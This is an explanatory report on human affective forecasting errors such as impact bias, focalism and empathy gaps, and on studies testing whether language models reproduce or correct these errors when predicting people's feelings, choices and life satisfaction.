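# Whether language models reproduce or correct human biases when predicting people's reactions

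## How people mispredict feelings, and where models now make the same predictions

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how an event will make someone feel. People do it whenever they choose a job, a partner or a place to live, and since the 1990s psychologists have compared these predictions with what people report afterwards. People usually predict correctly whether a feeling will be good or bad, and almost everyone knows that a pay rise feels better than a dismissal. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review of this research for the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, found that the errors are in how strong people expect a feeling to be and how long they expect it to last.

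Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make the same kind of prediction. Researchers use them to answer surveys in place of people, and developers use them to play the customers of other AI systems. Models also predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They are trained on human-written text, so they may well repeat people's errors. But that text also includes psychological research on those errors, which might allow a model to correct them. Models could also make errors that people do not, because they have no body and no past of their own. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what errors people make and what psychologists measured them against.

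### Forecast, experience and memory

On Monday, a dental patient expects Thursday's filling to be an 8 on a discomfort scale from 0 to 10. If someone asked her every minute during the filling, she would mostly answer 3, with a 6 when the drill gets close to the nerve and a 2 at the end. On Friday she tells a friend it was about a 4. The 8 is her forecast, the ratings during the filling are her experienced reaction, and the 4 is her remembered reaction.

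Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, drew these distinctions for economists, using the terms predicted, instant and remembered utility. They wanted to separate all three from the usual economic meaning of utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. They give the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters, so his choices don't reflect his pain.

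Ordinary memory is better than that, but it is still distorted. The dental patient remembers a 4 because 4 is the average of her worst minute and her last one. Kahneman and colleagues call this the peak-end rule. Some of their evidence comes from patients at a Toronto hospital who rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of the worst and final ratings correlated .67 with the overall judgement. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but length correlated only .03 with that judgement. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in half of them. The added minute was unpleasant, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Those who had it rated the procedure better afterwards, even though they had been through more discomfort.

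In the Toronto work, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort of 53 of the patients minute by minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated .71 with what the patients said later. So people can judge someone else's discomfort fairly well while watching it, though forecasting it from a description is harder.

The impact bias is an error of forecasting, and its size is the distance between forecast and experience. On a scale where higher numbers mean happier, for a group of people and a given event:

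*impact bias = s × (mean forecast − mean experienced reaction)*

*s* is +1 for a good event and −1 for a bad one, so a positive result always means that people forecast a bigger effect than they later reported. Impact bias covers errors about both strength and duration, though older papers call the error about duration the durability bias. Because the formula uses averages, it can hide individual errors. If half a group forecast far too high and the other half too low by the same amount, the impact bias would be zero even though every forecast was wrong.

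Faulty memory can then hide a bad forecast. Coleman describes a study of kidney patients who expected their quality of life, on a scale of 0 to 100, to be about 25 points higher a year after a transplant. They reported a gain of 15 points. They also remembered their life before the operation as much worse than they had rated it at the time, which would make their original forecast seem more accurate than it was. This may partly explain why experience does so little to correct the error.

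### The errors in four studies

Assistant professors at American universities work for several years towards a tenure decision, which either gives them a permanent post or costs them their job. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) surveyed current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. The 33 current ones who replied predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, in each of the ten years after getting or being denied tenure. The former ones, who already knew their outcome, reported their current happiness.

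Assistant professors' forecasts for the first five years after getting tenure averaged 5.90, while people in that position reported an average of 5.24. For the first five years after being denied tenure, forecasts averaged 3.42 and reports 4.71. The impact bias, which is the gap between forecast and report, was therefore 0.66 for the good news and 1.29 for the bad. For years six to ten, forecasts and reports did not differ reliably. The assistant professors correctly expected to get over the decision eventually, but they overestimated how long it would take.

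These data are thin, since only seven people in the sample had been denied tenure in the previous five years. The people who forecast their feelings were also different from those who reported them. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people who most dread a refusal may work hardest to avoid one, so those who are refused may be the ones who mind least. They therefore followed a single group of voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat. A month after the election, they reported 5.33. This sample was also small, since the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters by telephone.

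Supporters of the winner, George Bush, made no reliable error, and neither did single students who predicted how happy a new relationship would make them. Gilbert and colleagues pooled their studies of romance, tenure and the election, and estimated the size of the bias (as a correlation) at .38 to .41 for bad events and .02 to .12 for good ones. In this paper the impact bias appears mostly in predictions about bad events, though other research has found larger errors about good ones. Psychologists also dispute how much of the bias comes from the way researchers word their questions.

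Gilbert and colleagues argue that people mispredict their reactions to misfortune in particular because they are very good at making themselves feel better, through excuses, second thoughts and silver linings, and do not know it. They call this ability a psychological immune system, and the failure to allow for it immune neglect. Before the election, for example, the Richards voters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a prospective governor and expected to rate him the same if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60. The same paper reports laboratory experiments that varied how easy it was to explain bad news away. In one, an unflattering personality assessment came either from a computer program or from a team of skilled clinicians. Forecasters expected their distress to last equally long in both conditions.

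Immune neglect cannot explain why people overestimate the pleasure of good news, since nobody needs to recover from it. Psychologists explain this with focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much one will think about the event and underestimating how far other events will shape one's thoughts and feelings. In the standard demonstration, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, recruited 27 college football fans at the University of Virginia about two months before a game against North Carolina. The fans forecast their general happiness, on a nine-point scale, for the days after a win and after a loss. Before forecasting, some fans, chosen at random, completed what looked like an unrelated questionnaire. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten everyday activities on a particular day just after the game, then filled in an hourly timetable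 for that day.

Virginia won, and fans who had not done the timetable exercise reported being 0.14 points below their usual level the next day, after predicting that a win would leave them 1.43 above it. Fans who had done the exercise predicted they would be 0.08 above and reported being 0.54 below. The exercise removed most of the exaggeration from the predictions without mentioning football or feelings. It is less certain that it made them more accurate, because with 27 people the difference between the two groups' errors was only marginally significant (p = .10). But a larger companion study supports the explanation. On Mondays and Tuesdays after games, fans at two universities wrote down what they had been thinking about that day, and three of the 283 entries mentioned Saturday's football.

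Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, asked people to predict others' feelings rather than their own, as the professors, voters and fans had done. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. On a scale from −5 to +5, each student rated either their own life satisfaction or that of a student with the same values and interests at one of the other universities. Students' ratings of their own satisfaction differed by 0.01 points between the two regions after adjustment for demographic differences. Students who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied than Midwesterners, by 0.57 points among Midwestern raters and 0.64 among Californian raters.

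Californians were far happier with their climate, by more than two points, and the students who imagined life elsewhere correctly predicted that they would be happier with it. When asked directly, the students also said that climate matters less than job prospects, money or friends. But they gave climate too much weight when judging life overall, because it was what set the two places apart. Schkade and Kahneman call this the focusing illusion. It is similar to focalism, but involves focusing on a feature of someone's life rather than an event. The survey compared people who already lived in each region, so it doesn't show how moving to California would affect any one of them.

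The empathy gap is a different sort of mistake, which depends on the predictor's own state. People who are calm and comfortable underestimate how far hunger, pain, fear or embarrassment would change what they want and do (a cold-to-hot gap). People already in such a state have trouble imagining being without it (a hot-to-cold gap). *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 study in which Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a campus gym to read about three hikers lost without food or water. Participants said whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. Half answered before exercising and half just after, when they were hot and thirsty themselves. Thirst was chosen by 57 per cent of those asked before exercise and 88 per cent of those asked after. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61 per cent chose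 thirst before exercise and 92 per cent after.

The gym study shows that people's answers changed with something that had no bearing on the hikers. It cannot show which answer was right, because there were no real hikers to ask. An experiment on embarrassment by some of the same researchers included a real situation for comparison. Some students received a real offer of five dollars to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and others only imagined the offer. Those who imagined it overestimated how willing others would be to dance.

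The impact bias leads people to overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness over months, but the empathy gap leads them to underestimate how much a strong feeling will affect them while it lasts. Toning down every forecast would therefore improve predictions about tenure and worsen those about the dance.

### From one's own feelings to someone else's

Van Boven and colleagues argue that people predict others' reactions by imagining themselves in the same situation and then adjusting for perceived differences, so errors in predicting their own reactions carry over to their predictions about others. In one of their studies, 79 per cent of participants who read about stranded hikers said, without prompting, that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. Women also imagined themselves in the place of a man with testicular cancer, and men in the place of a woman whose baby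 nearly died at birth. The gym data fit this account, because people's own thirst affected their predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves.

People don't always assume that others feel as they do. In *More Than Skin Deep* (2012), O'Brien and Ellsworth found that people standing outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold would bother somebody else, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst would. Both effects vanished when the other person held opposing political views. Apparently people stop predicting from their own state once the other person seems different enough, though ignoring that state doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

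Predictions about strangers can also miss by a wide margin. Coleman cites a survey in which healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 out of 9 and people with a chronic illness such as diabetes or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9, a difference too small to be reliable. The healthy group had guessed that the ill would rate theirs at 3.9. Knowing someone with the condition seems to help. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated 43 per cent bad moods and 32 per cent good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 per cent bad and 53 per cent good.

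A language model that predicts feelings always predicts someone else's, like a student in Ohio judging a student in Los Angeles. It doesn't go through the event itself, so its forecast can be checked only against what people report. The California survey is therefore a closer human counterpart than the tenure or football studies, even though the best-known figures on impact bias come from people forecasting their own feelings.

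### Where language models predict feelings

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text from websites, books and forums. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the numbers slightly so that what actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. If it gets the opening of a diary entry, it carries on in the diarist's voice. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. If someone asks the assistant how the diarist feels, it gives an answer about her.

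The training text includes forecasts of feelings, such as posts by people dreading a tenure vote; reports from the moment, such as messages written on the night of a breakup; and memories, such as memoirs written decades later. The training procedure does not separate them, and it rewards a good guess at the next word in all three.

In silicon sampling, researchers use a language model's answers in place of those of human participants. The prompt describes a person, perhaps by age, sex, region and politics, and asks the model to answer a survey question as that person. The researcher repeats this with hundreds of descriptions and treats the answers as a sample. The method is cheap and quick, and it can reach groups that are hard to recruit. But the tenure study shows how much the answers should depend on which person the prompt describes. A faithful simulation should average about 3.4 on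 the seven-point scale for assistant professors imagining a refusal, and about 4.7 for professors who were refused in the past few years. A model that averaged 3.4 for both groups would match people's forecasts but mislead researchers about how refused professors feel.

The second use is simulating users. A developer who wants to test a customer-service chatbot can have another language model play a customer with a given problem and temperament, such as a late parcel and a short temper, and run thousands of conversations overnight. The simulated customer may then give a satisfaction score, which is a useful prediction only if it matches what real customers would say after the same exchange. Even then, it would match their memory of how they felt, which the most intense moment and the ending may have distorted.

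With AI feedback, the prediction is harder to see. A model acting as judge reads a request and two possible responses and labels the better one. Developers use these preference labels to evaluate or train other models. Often the choice has little to do with feelings, as when one response gets a sum wrong, but sometimes it depends on how a person will feel. Suppose a student in Ohio asks whether she should transfer to Los Angeles for the weather. One response tells her she will be much happier there, and the other says the sunshine will probably matter less than her friends and her coursework. A judge that prefers the more encouraging response has in effect made the Midwesterners' forecast for her, but the label shows only which response it preferred.

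## The view that models reproduce people's errors

A judge model that makes the Midwesterners' forecast for the student in Ohio may well have learned it from Midwesterners. People who have never lived in Los Angeles have written a great deal about how happy they would be there. A model trained to continue such writing learns what people expect of California, whether or not those expectations are right.

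The argument is stronger because people write about an event mostly while they are preoccupied with it. A woman who fears redundancy may post about it for weeks, and strangers who have to imagine her situation reply with advice and tell her how she will feel. Two years later she has another job and posts about the traffic. That post is evidence that her fears were exaggerated, but it doesn't mention the redundancy, so a model has little chance of connecting the two. The football fans' diaries also hardly ever mentioned Saturday's game. A model that took the moments when people do write about an event as typical would pick up focalism from the text alone.

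On this view, a model's prediction should land near people's forecasts and away from what people go on to report. For a group of people and a given event, a simple ratio expresses this:

*share of the human error reproduced = (M − E) ÷ (F − E)*

*M* is the model prediction, *F* the mean human forecast and *E* the mean experienced reaction. In the tenure study, *F* was 3.42 and *E* was 4.71 for the first five years after a refusal. A model that predicted 3.42 would score 1, and one that predicted 4.71 would score 0. A prediction of 5.20 would score below 0 because its error would be in the opposite direction from the human forecast's. If models copy people's errors, scores should be close to 1. Calculating the score requires all three numbers, but the main studies of language models have only two.

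Models can at least learn a mistaken belief. Most people support action on climate change, but they widely underestimate how many others do. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether four models could predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to pay towards it. The predictions, particularly Claude's, were off by about 5 percentage points and correlated .77 with people's actual guesses. But the researchers asked the models to predict the mistaken belief. The view that models reproduce people's errors also requires them to show the same mistake when asked how many people are actually willing to pay.

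### Predicting other people's choices

Gambles for money allow a cleaner test than feelings do, because psychologists have recorded thousands of real choices and there is an exact definition of the rational one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems from a public dataset in which at least 15 people answered each problem. One such problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $10. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

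*expected value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …*

The gamble has an expected value of $6, so someone who always maximises expected value chooses it over a certain $5. Many people would rather have the $5.

Liu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, to predict what a human participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions correlated .94 with the expected-value rule and .61 with the participants' real choices. Those choices correlated only .48 with the rule. More capable models tended to follow the rule more closely, with a correlation of .57 for the small Llama and .80 for the large one. Without written reasoning, the models matched neither the rule nor the participants well, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would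 choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

The gap between .94 and .48 makes the models look somewhat more extreme than they were. With written reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so their predictions were all or nothing, like those of the expected-value rule. Participants split 60–40 or 70–30 on many problems, which lowers their correlation with any all-or-nothing rule. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models what share of people would pick each option, which allowed for splits, the predictions followed expected value only slightly less closely.

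So these models predicted that people would act more rationally than they do. To test whether people make the same error about each other, Liu and colleagues used an earlier experiment by other psychologists. Participants in that experiment saw 47 choices another person had made between bundles of sweets, and ranked them by how much each revealed a liking for one particular sweet. Taking that sweet alone over a bundle of two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking a bundle that happens to include it. People's rankings correlated .98 with those of a model that assumes rational choosers, and GPT-4o's rankings, again with written reasoning, correlated .97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, people's rankings departed further from the rational model, and GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with people's (.87) than with those of the best rational model (.74).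 That is hard to explain if GPT-4o was only calculating the rational answer, and it is the best evidence in the paper that models share people's assumptions about each other.

However, each task lacks one of the three numbers. For the gambles, there are model predictions and real choices but no human predictions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For the sweets, there are human and model judgements but no record of what the chooser really liked, so there is no way to tell whether either judgement was mistaken. In place of the missing human predictions about gambles, Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others' choices to be closer to expected value than their own. People still expected others to avoid or seek risks in the usual situations, but less strongly. Human predictions therefore lie between real choices and the rational rule,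 while GPT-4o's almost matched the rule. GPT-4o would probably score more than 1 on the ratio above, which means that it made the same error as people, but a larger one.

Liu and colleagues suspect two causes. Editors remove mistakes in reasoning from books and articles before models train on them, and raters in post-training may reward responses that match what they expect of people rather than what people do. Both would lead models to overestimate how rationally people choose, but neither has much to do with the redundancy posts. Expecting a stranger to weigh a gamble calmly ignores her fear of losing, an error closer to an empathy gap than to impact bias.

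Later work on simulated participants also supports this view. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers business experiments in which people decide how much stock to order or forecast next-day demand. On average, the models' decisions were closer to the optimum than those of human participants. But like the human forecasters, the models overreacted to noise when demand was stable and reacted too little when it was changing, though to a different degree.

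### Predicting life satisfaction from a profile

Life satisfaction is closer to this report's subject than gambles are. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used data from 64,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers to up to 46 questions into a profile that included age, health, income, religion and how much freedom the person felt they had. Four models then used the profiles to predict each person's life satisfaction: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared each prediction with the person's own rating.

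GPT's and Llama's predictions were each off by 1.57 points on average, and those of Gemma, the least accurate model, by 1.80. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, but it had an advantage. The researchers fitted it to the real ratings of four-fifths of the sample before testing it on the rest, and gave the models none. The prompt also asked for a score from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), shows that people's ratings averaged 7.01. The predictions of GPT, Llama and Claude came close, averaging between 6.93 and 7.34. Gemma's averaged 6.00, which accounts for some of its larger error.

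The models' errors were largest for respondents who rated their lives at 4 or below, and smallest for those between 6 and 8. This is because the predictions varied less than people's ratings, and a model that puts nearly everyone between 5 and 9 will be badly wrong about a person at 2. The standard deviation was 2.28 for people's ratings and between 1.07 and 1.36 for the models', so the predictions were 41 to 53 per cent less spread out.

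To see what drove the predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on people's ratings and on each model's predictions, and compared the weight of each factor with the others held constant. The models gave too much weight to unemployment, poor health and the importance a person attaches to democracy. All except Claude also gave too much weight to education, which has little connection with satisfaction once income and health are accounted for. The models gave too little weight to income and to feeling free to run one's own life.

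These errors look like ones people make. Outsiders notice unemployment and illness in someone's life, much as the students in the California study noticed the weather. Healthy people made a similar mistake about the happiness of the chronically ill. Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace the models' errors to how people write. Public discussion treats education as a mark of success, and Western writing dwells on the psychological harm of losing a job, while a sense of control over one's life gets less attention than it deserves.

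Differences between countries also fit this explanation. With personal circumstances held constant, people's ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, with Mexico, Colombia and Peru near the top and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe at the bottom. The models mostly predicted ratings within half a point of the United States. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere, which was too shallow for less developed countries and too steep for richer ones. Their errors were also larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which contribute less of the text that models train on.

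Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested their explanation with invented facts. They had another model write fake research papers claiming, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They put the papers in the prompt and added one activity to each survey profile. Some profiles got one of the two activities from the papers. Others got something in between that the papers hadn't mentioned, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The life satisfaction predicted by GPT, Gemma and Llama fell gradually as the activities became less like hearing unicorn voices and more like having a dinosaur companion. When the researchers swapped the claims, it rose instead. Papers on unrelated nonsense had no such effect, and Claude's predictions changed only slightly.

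In the experiment, three of the models extended a written claim to things that sound similar. Advice columns about one misfortune could shape predictions about another in the same way. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because a reader who accepted that dinosaur companions make people miserable might reasonably worry about dragons too, and no human participants did the task. The claims were also in the prompt, whereas the copying argument is about text from training.

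With personal circumstances held constant, Claude had predicted that satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would match or exceed satisfaction in the United States. Adding one true sentence to the prompt, that sub-Saharan countries tend to report lower satisfaction, moved its predictions for all four below the US level and closer to people's own ratings, but they were still too high. It also changed Claude's predictions for Latin America, although the sentence didn't mention that region.

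### Six newer models

These were small or mid-sized models, well behind the frontier by late 2026. One of the researchers, Powdthavee, has since repeated the exercise with six newer models in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026). In September 2026, Powdthavee gave them profiles of 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories and told them to answer "as that person would most likely answer", with a whole number from 1 to 10. Respondents had placed their household on a ten-step ladder of incomes in their country, so Powdthavee could compare how satisfaction changes with income in people's ratings and in the predictions.

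| | Rise in average satisfaction per income step | Average spread within an income group | Compression | Change in relative spread per income step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.168 | – | −0.049 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.864 | 60% | −0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.898 | 59% | −0.046 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.642 | 24% | −0.063 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.977 | 55% | −0.048 |
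| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.021 | 53% | −0.075 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.945 | 56% | −0.079 |

All six models overestimated how steeply satisfaction rises with income, by 10 to 31 per cent. Their predictions also varied far less than people's ratings. Gemini came closest to the human spread, but the ranking may not be reliable because Powdthavee did not use identical settings for every model. For example, Gemini kept its default thinking mode, while GPT had reasoning switched off.

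The last column of the table covers which groups vary most. Poor people differ from one another in life satisfaction more than better-off people do. Suppose the spread is 3 in a poor group and 2 in a richer one, and a model's predictions have spreads of 1.5 and 1. The model has halved the variation but kept its pattern. To separate the pattern from the overall amount of variation, Powdthavee divided each income group's spread by the average spread for the same source, whether people or a model. The lowest income group's spread was about 45 per cent above average in people's ratings and 58 per cent above in Claude's predictions. DeepSeek and Claude matched the overall human trend almost exactly, and the other four models exaggerated it. None of the six reproduced the full pattern across the ten income groups exactly, but all showed more variation among the poor, the unemployed and people who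 felt little control over their lives.

Compression sounds like stereotyping, but a good predictor would show some of it too. The variance of people's ratings, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

*total variance = variance between the averages for different profiles + average variance among people with the same profile*

Two women with the same job, income, health and family may rate their lives at 5 and 9. The best single guess from their profile is 7 for both, so even the best possible predictions leave out the variation among people with the same profile. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions fitted to the real ratings also compressed them. He also took only one prediction per profile, and asking for the most likely answer encourages a typical one. Compression is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count very unhappy people, but it isn't enough to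 show that models copy human errors.

The two studies measured the effect of income differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Pataranutaporn and colleagues held health, employment, education and the other factors constant, and found that older models gave income too little weight. Powdthavee's slopes include everything that tends to come with a higher income, and they showed newer models making satisfaction rise too fast with income. A model could make both errors if it overrates the harm of illness and unemployment, which are more common among the poor.

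A further experiment gives a rough idea of how much of Claude's income slope comes from income alone. Powdthavee took 2,000 profiles and assigned each of them all ten income positions in turn, leaving everything else unchanged. Claude's predictions rose by 0.154 points per step, compared with 0.262 in the main analysis, so roughly 40 per cent of the slope seems to come from other details in the profile. The 0.154 is not comparable with the human slope of 0.217, which also includes the other differences between rich and poor people. It is still unclear whether the newer models give income itself too much weight or too little.

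### What people predict from the same information

Neither life-satisfaction study asked people to make the predictions that the models made. Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) provide a partial comparison for income. In *From wealth to well-being?*, they asked people across the income range to report their own happiness and predict that of others at different incomes. Participants' predictions were fairly accurate for higher incomes, but they greatly overestimated how dissatisfied people on low incomes would be. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that better-off participants were more likely to exaggerate the link between money and happiness. If better-off people also write more of the text that models train on, a model that copies people's errors should exaggerate this link considerably.

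The newer models err in the same direction as Aknin's participants, but only modestly, and the older ones erred in the opposite direction once other circumstances were held constant. This is some evidence against the view that models simply copy people's errors. But the comparison is loose, because Aknin and colleagues asked people to judge from income, which draws attention to it, while the models had dozens of other facts about each person. A better test would give people the same survey profiles and ask them to predict the same 1-to-10 ratings. The survey already contains the real ratings, so only the human forecasts are missing.

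Even that test would provide little evidence about reactions to events. Each person answered the survey only once, so the unemployed respondents include people who lost their jobs last month and people who have been out of work for ten years. A model that overstates the average gap between the employed and the unemployed has misjudged a difference between groups, whereas impact bias concerns change after an event. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that they did not test change over time.

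Research on health apps comes closer to a full comparison, though mostly for behaviour rather than feelings. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) used four earlier studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In one of the smoking studies, an app sometimes arranged for smokers to get feedback from a person, and the smokers later rated how much effort they had put into preparing to quit. Albers and colleagues described a smoker's state of mind to five open-weight models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, and asked how much effort that smoker would make with or without the feedback. They asked human raters the same questions.

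The best models were about as accurate as the raters, but between 40 and 200 real responses for each thing the app could do gave much better estimates than any model or the raters. In the study of persuasive messages, the raters' predictions of effort were worse than assuming average effort every time. Albers and colleagues conclude that the predictions were poor because behaviour is hard to imagine, for people and models alike. That is compatible with models reproducing people's errors, but Albers and colleagues compared the size of the errors rather than their direction. If the raters expected too much effort and the models too little, the two could be equally accurate while making opposite errors.

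Models might also reach the same answers as people in a different way. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the purchase was a treat or an upgrade, and people shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because indulgent settings make them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice, not with people answering the same questions, so the result depends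 on the theory being right. But if models do reach people's answers in a different way, an exercise that corrects people, like the football fans' timetable, may not correct a model.

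## The view that models correct people's errors

The timetable improved the football fans' forecasts by changing what they imagined. People can also forecast their reaction to an event without imagining it, by asking someone who has been through it. Models train on text that includes reports from an enormous number of such people, so a model might use this method better than any one person could.

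### Asking someone who has been there

Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson tested this advice in 2009 with speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female undergraduates each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with one of eight men. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile that, according to Time, included details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. After predicting, each woman also received the information she had missed, so all the women had the same information when they met the man. Predictions based on a stranger's rating were off by half as much as those based on the profile. The paper's abstract gives the number of women as 25, perhaps because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier rating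 to use.

The team also had 88 students write a story, supposedly so that someone could sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others made their predictions knowing only how one student had felt after getting the least flattering type. All the students were then given that type, whose description said that such people's partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. Knowing the other student's reaction reduced the prediction error by 63 per cent.

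Few people believed this would work. Even after their dates, 75 per cent of the women thought the profile would have given the better prediction. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the team later repeated the result in Korea and found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', though people expected friends' reports to be more useful.

The women on the speed dates enjoyed themselves more than they had predicted, so the dates are not an example of impact bias. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson that fits better. Participants received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, probably because they pictured the prize and forgot about the boredom. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted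 accurately, because that person's rating already reflected the boredom. Another person's report can therefore remove focalism without the forecaster having to think of everything else that will happen.

Asking someone else has an obvious drawback, which is that people differ. Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the 2009 paper on this. Other people's reports win when individual differences are small and errors of imagination are large, and they lose when the opposite is true. A little arithmetic shows why a model might do better than a single neighbour. If the people reporting are a random sample, and we know nothing about how the forecaster differs from them, then:

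*average squared error from using n reports = σ² × (1 + 1/n)*

σ is the standard deviation of people's reactions to the event. Suppose it is 20 points on a 100-point scale. One stranger's report will then typically be off by about 28 points, and the average of a hundred reports by about 20. Someone whose imagination is typically off by 25 points should ignore the single stranger and trust the hundred. Further reports add almost nothing, because the remaining 20 points are the differences between people.

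A model's training text contains far more than a hundred reports on common events such as breakups, and the prompt may also give details about the person that reduce the remaining error. But the reports are not a random sample. If most of them come from people who are still upset, like the posts about redundancy, even a million reports will give a very precise prediction that is too gloomy.

People also discount what others report about their own experience. Walsh and Ayton analysed the answers of 591 people, nearly all of them students, who imagined receiving a diagnosis and predicted how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read that they had kidney disease and would need dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, and a third group got both pieces. Predictions were lowest among those who had only the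 description and highest among those who had only the patients' average, but even they predicted less than 6.5. They seem to have assumed they would take the illness harder than the patients had. None of the participants became ill, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' average as the right answer.

A model is not at risk of kidney disease, and it has no reason to treat a stranger as an exception when it predicts their feelings. This is the best argument for expecting it to use other people's reports more fully than people do. However, prompts nearly always describe the event, so a model is in the position of the people who got both the description and the patients' average. Those people's predictions were further from that average than the predictions of people who got the average alone.

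### Ratings of pictures, words and videos

Apart from survey experiments and users' satisfaction scores, most of the evidence that models predict feelings well comes from emotion research, where people report how something they see makes them feel. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 519 people on 354 videos and 300 images. The people and the model answered the same question about how far each item "makes you feel" a given emotion. They rated the videos on 48 emotions and broader qualities, such as pleasantness, and the images on eight. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .71 and .77 for the two sets of videos and .80 for the images.

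Those correlations are high compared with how well people agree with one another. In the larger set of videos, one person's ratings of an emotion typically correlated .43 with other people's, and the averages of two groups of five people correlated .62. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated .65 with the average of all the raters. This comparison favours the model slightly, because the average of all the raters is steadier than the average of five. Still, GPT-4.1's ratings are a better guide than one viewer's to how a video makes the average viewer feel.

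Other models and materials give similar results. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) compared five models with published human ratings of words and images. On one well-known set of images, GPT-4o's ratings correlated .89 with people's for valence (how pleasant something is) and .81 for arousal (how stirring it is). Across the models and materials, arousal was the hardest quality to predict. *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* also found that GPT-4 predicted arousal less well than valence, with correlations of .72 and .87. Some of this success may come from memory, since the human ratings Ogg and colleagues used had been public for 8 to 26 years and the models may have trained on them.

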